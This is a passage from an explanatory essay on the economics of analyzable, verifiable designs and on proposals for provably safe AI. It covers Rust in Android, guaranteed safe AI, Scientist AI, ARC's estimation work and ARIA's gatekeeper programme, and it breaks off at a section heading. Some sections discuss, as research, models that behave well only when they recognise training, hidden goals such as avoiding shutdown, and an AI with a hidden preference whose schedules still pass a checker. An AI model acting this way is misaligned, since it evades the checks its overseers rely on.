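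Donaldson has begun a project called Keystone, which aims to build formally verified software for running language models. Such a proof could establish that a computer carries out a model's arithmetic correctly, but not whether the model's advice is good.

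## Which conditions let analyzability survive?

AI agents have made proof much cheaper, but a developer choosing between two designs has other costs to weigh. The analyzable design pays off for its maker when

F × L > G + V + D

F is the number of failures the analyzable design would prevent over the product's life, and L is the maker's share of the loss from each failure. G is the income the maker loses because the analyzable design is slower, is less accurate or has fewer features. V is the extra cost of verifying the design, and D is the cost of starting to sell it later.

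### A worked example

Suppose a company is choosing control software for a pump that gives drugs to hospital patients. The figures here are invented. The analyzable design would prevent four serious failures, each causing $5 million of harm. The company would pay for only 10% of that harm, and patients, hospitals and insurers would bear the rest. Choosing the analyzable design would cost the company $3 million in lost sales, $6 million in verification and $4 million in delays.

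| Situation | F × L ($ million) | G + V + D ($ million) | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays 10% of the harm | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 + 6 + 4 = 13 | Opaque |
| Company pays all of the harm | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 + 6 + 4 = 13 | Analyzable |
| Company pays 10%, but a regulator requires $12 million of tests that a proof would replace | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 + (6 − 12) + 4 = 1 | Analyzable |
| Company pays 10%, and AI cuts verification to 0.3 and delay to 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.8 | Opaque |
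| Company pays 20%, with the same cheap proof | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.8 | Analyzable |

Full liability leads the company to choose the analyzable design because it can no longer ignore most of the harm. Certification has the same effect by making the opaque design expensive to approve. Inexpensive proof isn't enough by itself here, because the lost sales alone exceed what the company would save on failures.

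The company has to guess F, and it may guess too high. Smith found that only 14% of the flaws in the Standard Mail Guard were of a kind that formal assurance could detect. If a proof prevented only 14% of the pump's four failures, F would be 0.56. Even with full liability, the left side would then be $2.8 million, less than the $3 million in lost sales, so the company would choose the opaque design even if proof were free and caused no delay. L also has a ceiling, since a company worth $10 million cannot pay for $50 million of harm.

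Bank fraud provides some evidence that L changes how companies behave. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares countries by who had to prove their case when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal. American banks had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. This suggests that liable banks spent their money more effectively, but the comparison covers only a few countries and doesn't show that those banks chose provable systems.

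The loss often falls on someone who had no part in the purchase. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but not $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon. Anderson and Moore describe a proposal from 2000 by Camp and Wolfram to treat security flaws like pollution and let companies trade vulnerability credits.

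### Six candidate conditions

The earlier cases suggest six conditions that might help an analyzable design survive. The entries below are rough judgements. "Cost to maker" means that failures are costly and visible, and that the maker pays for them.

| Case | Short, stable specification | Cost to maker | Cannot be patched | Evidence demanded | Small performance gap | Small core | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
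| Paris Métro line 14 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intel's arithmetic circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's design checks | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| CompCert in aircraft | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Credit scorecards | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| seL4 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | In a niche |
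| CompCert for everyday software | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| A1 operating systems | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| VIPER | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Hand-designed image features | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A small performance gap fits the cases best. All six designs that survived had one, and none of the four that failed did. This evidence is partly circular, because a gap tends to look small once buyers have accepted it. The CompCert compiler is a better test, because it was slower than its main rivals in the general market but faster than the only alternative Airbus could get approved. The size of the gap therefore depends on which rivals the rules allow.

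The cases also fit the idea that analyzability survives where failures are expensive for the maker. Intel invested heavily in proof after paying for the Pentium's division error, and Amazon checks the designs of services whose failures would drive customers away. Failures must also be visible, or nobody will hold the maker responsible for them. AI tools are exposing more of them, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that they have left maintainers "completely overwhelmed".

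A demand for evidence helps analyzable designs survive if someone enforces it. Military buyers waived their own requirements for secure operating systems, which left Honeywell and Digital with few customers. Outside demand isn't necessary, though, since Intel and Amazon used formal methods without anyone else requiring it. Those who demand evidence also rarely require proof. According to Computer Things, aviation's DO-178C doesn't require formal methods, and probably no software regulation does. Regulated companies that use proof probably do so because it produces the required evidence at lower cost.

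Proof requires a short, stable specification, but some other kinds of analyzability don't. Credit scorecards survived even though nobody can specify who will repay a loan, because lenders only needed to see how the model reached its score. A good specification also doesn't create demand, as VIPER's developers discovered.

Of the candidate conditions, being unable to patch a product fits the cases worst. Neither Intel's circuits nor VIPER could be patched cheaply, but only Intel's proofs became routine. Amazon can patch its software at any time, yet it still checks its designs. Being unable to patch a product probably favours proof only because it makes each failure more expensive, and L already includes that expense.

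VIPER was small enough to analyze and still failed, so a small core doesn't guarantee success. But it takes less work to verify, and it matters especially against attackers. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would turn up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000 (Anderson writes 100,000, but his figures imply a tenth of that), so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only about 1%.

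Anderson suggested that defenders could either keep the security-critical part small enough to find all its bugs, or remove a whole class of bugs at once with one change, such as a new compiler. He thought that companies selling operating systems were unlikely to offer a minimal core, because it would make applications harder to write and drive developers away. seL4's users avoid much of this problem by running Linux beside their critical software. The F-16's ground-collision monitor avoids a similar problem by letting pilots fly normally until the last moment.

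### Why the better design may still lose

The inequality describes a single choice by one company. Economists and programmers have also tried to explain how such choices can together leave a whole market with the worse design.

Gabriel's *The Rise of Worse is Better* contrasts two styles of design. The "MIT" style prioritizes correctness and a simple interface. Designers in the "New Jersey" style, which Gabriel associates with early Unix and C, will accept some loss of correctness to keep the internal code simple.

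His example is a program that asks the operating system to do something lengthy and is interrupted halfway. In the MIT style, the system backs out and has the program repeat its request automatically. Unix instead sometimes returned an error code, and every program had to check for it and retry. That made Unix simpler to write, but it gave people writing programs for it more work and more chances to make mistakes.

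Gabriel argues that the New Jersey style spreads faster. Unix and C offered perhaps 50–80% of what people wanted, but they ran on small, slow machines and were easy to move to new ones. Once they were everywhere, many people worked on improving them, and users got used to their faults. An MIT-style design arrived late because the last 20% of the functions took 80% of the effort.

This describes the term D well. Digital's secure system was still in field tests when its customers were moving to workstations. But Gabriel's distinction isn't the same as the one between analyzable and opaque designs. VIPER's designers put simplicity first, as he recommends, and its simplicity made it slow. Gabriel was also unsure of his own argument. Under the pseudonym Bourbaki, he wrote *Worse is Better is Worse*, which calls him "dangerously wrong" to have published it.

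Gabriel observed that Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers in 1987, but that many more experts wanted to improve the C ones. Economists call this *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology gets better as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can then lock a market into a technology that is not the best available.

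Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by five points and the other half prefer B by five. Each sale makes a technology worth one point more to later buyers. If A's supporters happen to arrive first and give it a lead of six sales, even people who prefer B will choose A. Every later sale then goes to A and widens its lead. B may never recover, even if it would have improved faster with the same number of users.

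Operating systems fit this explanation, because people write applications for the system that already has the most users. Anderson adds that such markets make it rational to ship early and fix the faults later. Translation and image recognition don't fit the explanation, because learned systems displaced rule-based translators and hand-designed image features that had decades of work behind them. Increasing returns protect whichever design is established, and that may be the analyzable one. Blaming lock-in for a loss also requires showing that a better alternative existed at the time, which is doubtful for the A1 systems.

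The third explanation concerns what buyers can see. Anderson applies the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market to computer security. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the "lemons", are worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. Buyers would at first pay the average, $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons are left for sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

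A buyer of secure software is in a similar position. If two companies both promise security and only one has done the work, the careful company cannot charge enough to recover its costs. A machine-checked proof ought to help, because a customer can rerun the checker, but the customer must also understand the theorem and its assumptions. VIPER's customers, for example, read about "a proof" that turned out to have gaps.

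Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, and Anderson thinks it matters who pays. The American government evaluated products under the Orange Book and relied on the results itself. Under a later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, the company selling a product paid a commercial laboratory to evaluate it, so the company could look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory. One would expect disputed evaluations to be worse than most, so these cases don't show how common bad evaluations are.

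A certificate can even harm users. Someone accused on the basis of a forged digital signature might need a court to order the release of the product's design documents. Anderson warns that a court may be less willing to order this if the product is certified.

### Rust

The Rust programming language is a test of the six conditions because it was not among the cases used to derive them. Graydon Hoare began it at Mozilla, and version 1.0 came out in 2015. Programmers use Rust for the same jobs as C and C++, but its compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory.

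Every piece of data in Rust has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the data. At any moment there may be many borrowers who only read, or a single one who can write. No borrower may outlast the data. Consider this program:

```
let mut readings = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &readings[0];
readings.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
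```

The second line borrows the first reading. The third adds a reading, which may require moving the list to a larger block of memory and freeing the old one. The last line would then read from freed memory. An equivalent C++ program compiles and may print 10, print nonsense or crash. Rust's compiler rejects the program because the third line writes to the list while *first* still borrows from it. If the programmer prints *first* before adding the reading, the compiler accepts the program.

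The compiler does all this before the program runs, so these checks don't slow it down. The compiler cannot always tell whether a position lies inside a list, so Rust also checks positions while the program runs and stops the program if a position is out of range. Those checks usually slow the program only slightly. Programmers can mark code as *unsafe* to do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly, but they must then make sure that code is correct themselves.

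Rust meets most of the conditions. Its specification is short and the same for every program, so nobody has to write a new one. Its performance gap is small. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google moved giflib, an image library, from C to Rust without losing speed. Reviewers can concentrate on a small core of unsafe code. Google and Microsoft bear part of the cost of failure because they pay to fix their own products. Rust mostly lacks unpatchable products and an outside demand for evidence, but if the table is right, neither should be essential.

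### Android's figures

Android, Google's phone operating system, has the best long-term data. Memory errors made up about 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share wasn't only the result of other flaws becoming more common.

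Google reduced memory safety vulnerabilities without rewriting most of its old code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that using safe languages for new code quickly reduces the risk in the whole system. New code contains most of the undiscovered errors, because people have had years to find and fix errors in old code.

Vander Stoep counts about 5 million lines of Rust in Android and one potential memory vulnerability, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Google's C and C++ code in the past. One vulnerability is very little to calculate a rate from, and people have had less time to search the newer Rust code. But even if 49 more are undiscovered, the rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the older figure. Google's use of other memory-safe languages for new code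 and its stronger defences also contributed to Android's improvement. The potential vulnerability that Google found was harmless on phones with Android's default memory manager, which turned it into a crash.

Rust also seems to have reduced delay, whereas proof usually increases it. Android's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and they undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Many of the same people work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although teams may have chosen Rust for the projects that suited it best.

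These figures end in 2025. *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the November 2026 update, but its total includes flaws of every kind, so it doesn't show whether the share of memory errors is still falling.

### Where Rust has spread slowly

Older systems still consist mostly of C and C++. Botmonster Tech reports that Linux 7.3 contains about 120,000 lines of Rust out of 31 million, or 0.39%, and that more than half of the Rust came from outside libraries. In the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*, Microsoft engineer Victor Ciura writes that Rust is now among the company's best-supported internal languages but C++ "still dominates".

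Linux's leading developers disagree about how much Rust would help. Greg Kroah-Hartman thinks it would have prevented 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. Linus Torvalds says it fixes "a few easy bugs" but not logic errors. They may both be right, because most of the kernel's recorded vulnerabilities are small C mistakes, while the ones that recently made headlines were logic errors.

Replacing working code can introduce new vulnerabilities, as it did in Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Its developers switched the basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files to Rust versions. An audit found 113 problems in the new code, and Ubuntu's maker, Canonical, published 44 of them as vulnerabilities. None was a memory error. In some, a command checked a file's location before acting on it, and an attacker could swap the file in between. Rust's memory safety does not prevent such errors, just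 as the proofs about LOCK did not cover most of the Mail Guard's flaws.

AI may reduce the lock-in by making old code easier to replace. Agents translated the Bun project's 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, though Google's work on giflib still needed human oversight. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (Matsakis, 2026) calls Rust "a really good fit" for programming with agents. Matsakis has worked on Rust for years, so his enthusiasm is unsurprising, but agents do benefit from a compiler that reports memory mistakes immediately.

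### Famous cases are not a sample

Rust is an imperfect test, because its success was already well known. The ten cases in the table have the same problem. People write about Line 14 because it worked and about VIPER because it ended in a lawsuit. A company that tried proof for six months and gave up is unlikely to have published anything.

Analyzable designs have also won so completely in some areas that people no longer think of them as competing with anything. Compilers check types in millions of programs every day, and engineers calculate the loads on a bridge before building it. Counting such cases would make analyzability look much more successful.

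Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of six yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 64 ways. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, failures that kill people bring both lawsuits and regulators, so it is hard to tell which of the two led a company to use proof.

A fairer test would choose a group of projects before anyone knew how they would turn out. Lipner's count of Orange Book evaluations comes closest, because it includes every completed evaluation, whether or not the product became famous. Only 4 of the 76 were at A1. But it leaves out Digital's security kernel, which the company cancelled before its evaluation was complete.

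## Which AI designs aim to be safe by construction?

No short, stable specification fully describes what a general-purpose AI such as a chatbot should do, and no analyzable program performs nearly as well as a large neural network. Several research groups still want *alignment by construction*, which means building an AI system so that its safe behaviour follows from its design rather than having to be inferred from tests. They disagree about which part of the system to make analyzable.

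### What verifiers can prove about a trained network

The most direct approach is to train a network in the usual way and then prove it safe. Reluplex did this for some properties of the collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 weights each. Many later verifiers handle larger networks through *bound propagation*. The verifier starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take. If the final range contains no bad answer, the property holds.

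The calculated ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two units each copy it, and the network outputs the first copy minus the second. The true output is always 0. A verifier that records only ranges gives each copy a range of 0 to 1, so it calculates an output range of −1 to 1. These errors build up with every layer. Better verifiers track how the units depend on the input, or split the range into smaller pieces, but both methods take more computation.

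The annual competition for neural-network verification tools has included VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million weights. It is about 10,000 times the size of a collision-avoidance network, but the properties checked are much narrower. A typical one is that slightly changing certain pixels in one photograph cannot change the label the network gives it. Proving this doesn't show that the label is right, and the proof doesn't apply to any other photograph.

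Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them much less accurate. In 2023 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published some of the best results of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network labelled about 53% of the test photographs correctly. For about 35%, they could also prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of the photographs correctly, but without this kind of proof.

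Large language models are far beyond these methods. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can give GPT-5.6 random mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but cannot predict that rate by analysing the network. A more powerful verifier would still need a property to check, and "harmless" does not specify a range of numbers to check.

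### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using three components to analyse what an AI system does to its surroundings instead of what happens inside the network. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

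Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a water tank. In the world model, the water rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a minute while the valve is open. The specification limits the water level to 100 centimetres. With the water at 80 centimetres, the system requests to open the valve for t minutes. The verifier checks that 80 + 3t ≤ 100, so it approves any request for up to 6 minutes 40 seconds. This check doesn't depend on how the system chose t, so the system can be opaque.

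The guarantee lowers performance somewhat. If the water is really rising by 1 centimetre a minute, the valve could safely stay open for 20 minutes, but the verifier has to allow for the fastest rate. A more precise world model would reduce this loss.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A neural network that simulates the world without anyone understanding it is near the bottom. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers already write such models by hand for some aircraft controllers. The researchers expect AI will have to write much of the model for a system that deals with people or the economy.

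### Can anyone specify harm?

The most common objection, which Dalrymple and colleagues take seriously, is that nobody has a specification of harm to people. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a world model detailed enough to predict what happens to the people who follow the advice. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about whether some outcomes are harmful at all.

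They reply that a narrower property is often enough. A specification for a drug-discovery system could limit the toxicity of its molecules, and one for a robot could forbid collisions. They also suggest writing specifications in logic and using neural networks to connect words such as "person" to the physical world. But the proof then depends on whether those networks recognise a person, the same difficulty carmakers have with cameras.

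Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, recommend starting with computer security, where they think specifications are much easier. They call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This is too optimistic, because a computer that admits a thief with a stolen password still meets that specification. The trusted definitions behind the Signal proof were also far longer than one sentence.

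These replies work for systems with one job. A general assistant does thousands of jobs, and its developers don't know in advance what people will ask it to do, so they would need something much closer to a full definition of harm.

### The world outside the model

A second objection is that the world may be too complicated to model, in which case a proof about the model shows little about reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

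(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a million, this is 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, it is only 37%. Somebody has to estimate ε, though, and it is hard to estimate the chance of something nobody thought to include. Before Spectre, processor models that left out the cache had this problem.

Their next reply is that an AI system can seriously threaten people only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. That may be true, but the accurate model might be inside a network that nobody can read, and such models rank near the bottom of the researchers' own scale. Their last and most convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down, so others can dispute them.

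Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest allowing for everything a person might do and proving the system safe in every case. This can be very restrictive. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path, and the model allows people to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The pedestrian could be in front of the car in two thirds of a second. A car travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 5.3 metres to stop. Without braking, it covers the same distance in two thirds of a second, so it can always either stop in time or get past first. At any higher speed, it could be too close to stop in time but too far away to get past first. Even with instant reactions, the car would have to slow to 29 km/h whenever someone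 stood that close to its path.

### An agent that does the opposite

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that making AI safe by construction is mathematically impossible. Suppose a program f labels every possible AI agent "safe" or "unsafe". One can then build an agent that runs f on its own code and makes a dangerous request if f labels it safe, or a harmless one if f labels it unsafe. Every such program is therefore wrong about at least one agent. The paper adds that restricting f to a smaller collection of agents doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to decide which agents belong in the collection.

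The theorem is correct, but safety by construction doesn't require a verifier that can correctly label every agent as safe or unsafe. A verifier can approve only the agents it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are in fact safe. Rust's compiler treats memory errors this way. The practical danger is that a verifier might reject every AI system capable enough to be useful.

### Extracting the algorithm

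Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep the algorithms that machine learning discovers and discard the neural networks. Developers would first train a network, which would find an algorithm nobody knew how to write. Other AI tools would then work out what the network does and rewrite it as ordinary code. Finally, AI would prove that the code meets a human-written specification. The proof would be attached to the code, and special hardware would check it before running the code. Tegmark and Omohundro want every maker of powerful chips to build in such checks, so that nobody could run a powerful AI system without a proof.

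The finished system would be fully analyzable. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people eventually use will generally not be neural networks, because the inside of a language model looks "far too messy" to verify easily.

Researchers have extracted algorithms only from small networks. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained networks on 62 simple tasks that a programmer could solve with compact code, such as adding binary numbers. They built a tool that automatically turned the networks for 32 of the tasks into short Python programs, which nobody has done for a language model.

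Critics object that extraction may lose the ability that made the network worth having. The guarantees of Gross and colleagues weakened similarly as their proofs got shorter. Much of what a language model can do also depends on millions of facts about words, people and places, which may have no short description, so an extracted program might be as large as the network. XCON became hard to maintain with 6,200 readable rules, and a program with a billion rules would be no easier to analyse than the weights.

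Tegmark and Omohundro reply that an AI system could write the provable code directly, without anyone extracting it from a network, and that nobody needs to read the code because a machine checks the proof. AI agents have since shown that both ideas can work for ordinary software. However, Tegmark and Omohundro also observe that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. For those tasks, an AI system would have to write a kind of program that decades of work on rules and grammars failed to produce, and someone would still have to specify what counts as a good translation.

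### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build an AI system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Developers usually train a language model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers people like. Bengio thinks both steps can give the model goals that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown or pleasing the user.

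The central part of Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05.

Two rules govern the Predictor's training. The first is that measurements and proven results count as facts, but almost everything else counts only as a record of who wrote what. If a person writes that red is the best colour, the Predictor learns only that the person wrote it. It has to work out which claims are true, and it treats each claim's truth as one possible explanation of why people made it. This should lead it to explain human writing instead of copying it.

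The second rule, *consequence invariance*, is that training must never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team, Brazil, will lose and then plays badly to make it come true. A system rewarded for correct predictions about events it could influence might learn to do the same. The Predictor instead learns from a fixed dataset, which its answers cannot change.

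A separate program decides whether to release each of the Predictor's answers. Suppose someone asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% probability. The program then has the Predictor estimate the chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If that chance is 30%, far higher than if no answer were given, the program withholds the figure.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

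P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a plot succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger of 20 separate steps. If each mistake has a 10% chance and the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰. Mistakes with a common cause, such as a hidden goal, would be much more likely to occur together. The researchers argue that nothing in the training rewards a hidden goal, so C should be small too. This is plausible, but the proof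 assumes a limit on C, and nobody has measured either number for a real network.

The Predictor's weights would be as unreadable as any other network's, but its training procedure is analyzable, so the guarantee is about what kind of Predictor the procedure is likely to produce. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, dangers that the data don't indicate, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

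LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, meaning that training for accurate predictions also makes the Predictor safer. This doesn't mean that the system would match ordinary models, and LawZero has published no comparison. The design excludes training the system with rewards for results in the world, which is how developers improve today's agents. The Predictor also can't act on its own, so any agent would need extra code around it.

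Much of the system does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the program that sorts facts from claims but do not provide a finished method. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' models and block actions that seem too risky.

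### Estimates without samples

ARC leaves the network as it is and tries to calculate what it will do. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining formal verification with research on how networks work internally, though ARC accepts a good estimate where formal verification would require a proof.

Suppose a ReLU receives random inputs from a standard normal distribution. One could estimate its average output by trying 10,000 inputs, with a typical error of about 0.006. One could also calculate the average exactly, without sampling, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

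Doing this for a whole network is harder because the values one layer passes to the next no longer follow a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks each layer's averages, how its values vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

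The method is most useful for rare events. Trying a million inputs will probably miss an event with a probability of one in 100 million. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities that low to within 30%. This matters for safety because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, a model might behave well throughout training because it recognises that it is in training, and only a method that works from the weights could reveal what it would do elsewhere. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

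So far the method works only on networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. Training creates patterns that the method doesn't track. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects trained networks, the next step, to be much harder. The method is also often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has adapted it to run efficiently on chips.

Christiano describes the plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that any explanation has to leave things out, and that a model's hidden plans may contribute nothing to its performance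 in training. The method would then have to explain those plans while ignoring countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance.

ARC hopes that if its method works, developers will face only a "manageable alignment tax", meaning the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make an AI system aligned. Nobody can estimate this tax until the method works on a trained network.

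### Networks trained to be readable

Other researchers change the network so that people can understand how it works. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained weight-sparse transformers, which need far more computation than ordinary models. The researchers also had difficulty keeping these models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Christiano describes today's models as having trillions.

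Only the last stage of a *concept bottleneck model* is readable. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained one to identify 200 species of bird. A network first predicts whether each of 112 features, such as a red wing or a hooked beak, is present. A simple formula then calculates the species from those predictions alone. If the network gets the colour of a wing wrong, a birdwatcher can correct that entry and see the answer change. The best version was two or three percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network on birds, and about as accurate at grading knee X-rays.

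Guide Labs, an American company, applied a similar idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that it released in February 2026. The model predicts each word largely through a long list of concepts, some that people named in advance and others that it learned during training. The company says the model is about 90% as capable as existing models. If independent tests confirm this, Steerling-8B loses far less capability than weight-sparse models do.

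The design that sacrifices less performance also explains less, because the network that decides which concepts are present remains opaque. A user can see that the model treated a question as medical but not why. The concept scores may also carry extra information, so that the score for "red wing" partly reflects something else. Readable designs help people find mistakes, as the additive model did with asthma, but nobody has used one to prove that a language model is safe.

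### Proving only what the AI produces

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, initially backed the full version of guaranteed safe AI. It gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million and put Dalrymple in charge. The programme, which started in mid-2024, aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks each action. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025. One of them interviewed more than 80 people working in drug supply chains and built models of how medicines reach patients.

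ARIA then cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model had exceeded his expectations, so the abilities he wanted to fund would probably soon exist anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved false.

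In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director of the programme, which now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA is giving eight projects £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a call offering £2.5–3.5 million per team for security-critical software.

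This history supports the objection that provable safety may arrive too late, since frontier models spread before anyone had built the gatekeeper. But the same progress gave the programme better provers than it could have trained itself. Christiano responds to the timing concern differently, estimating a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they fail, he expects people to have months or years to find another approach, but thinks they will be too busy with emergencies to start from nothing.

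ARIA now plans to leave the AI opaque and prove properties only of its output, such as code. Dalrymple and colleagues had always allowed for this, because their verifier doesn't depend on how the AI works. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise suggest that even an unreadable system could be required to supply a proof with every action it recommends. The AI loses no ability, and people need to examine only the specification and its assumptions. This is the only one of these approaches that has already worked on software people use, as the proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries show.

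This kind of checking also works for plans. Suppose an AI system schedules vaccine deliveries, and the rules are that no box may spend more than eight hours outside a refrigerator, no van may carry more than 200 boxes, and every clinic must receive its order that day. Finding a good schedule for 500 clinics is hard, but a short program can add up the hours and boxes and reject any schedule that breaks a rule.

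The same AI may also answer patients' questions about the vaccine, and no program can check those answers in this way. The scheduling rules also leave the order of the clinics open, so an AI with a hidden preference could put the same clinic last every day and every schedule would still pass.

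## Can competing AI developers keep their systems analyzable?

ARIA is a public body, so it could change its plans without losing customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete to sell their models, so any of them that chose an analyzable design would face pressures like those that ended Digital's security kernel. The conditions that helped analyzable designs survive elsewhere give a rough idea of how such a design would fare.

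### The conditions applied to frontier models

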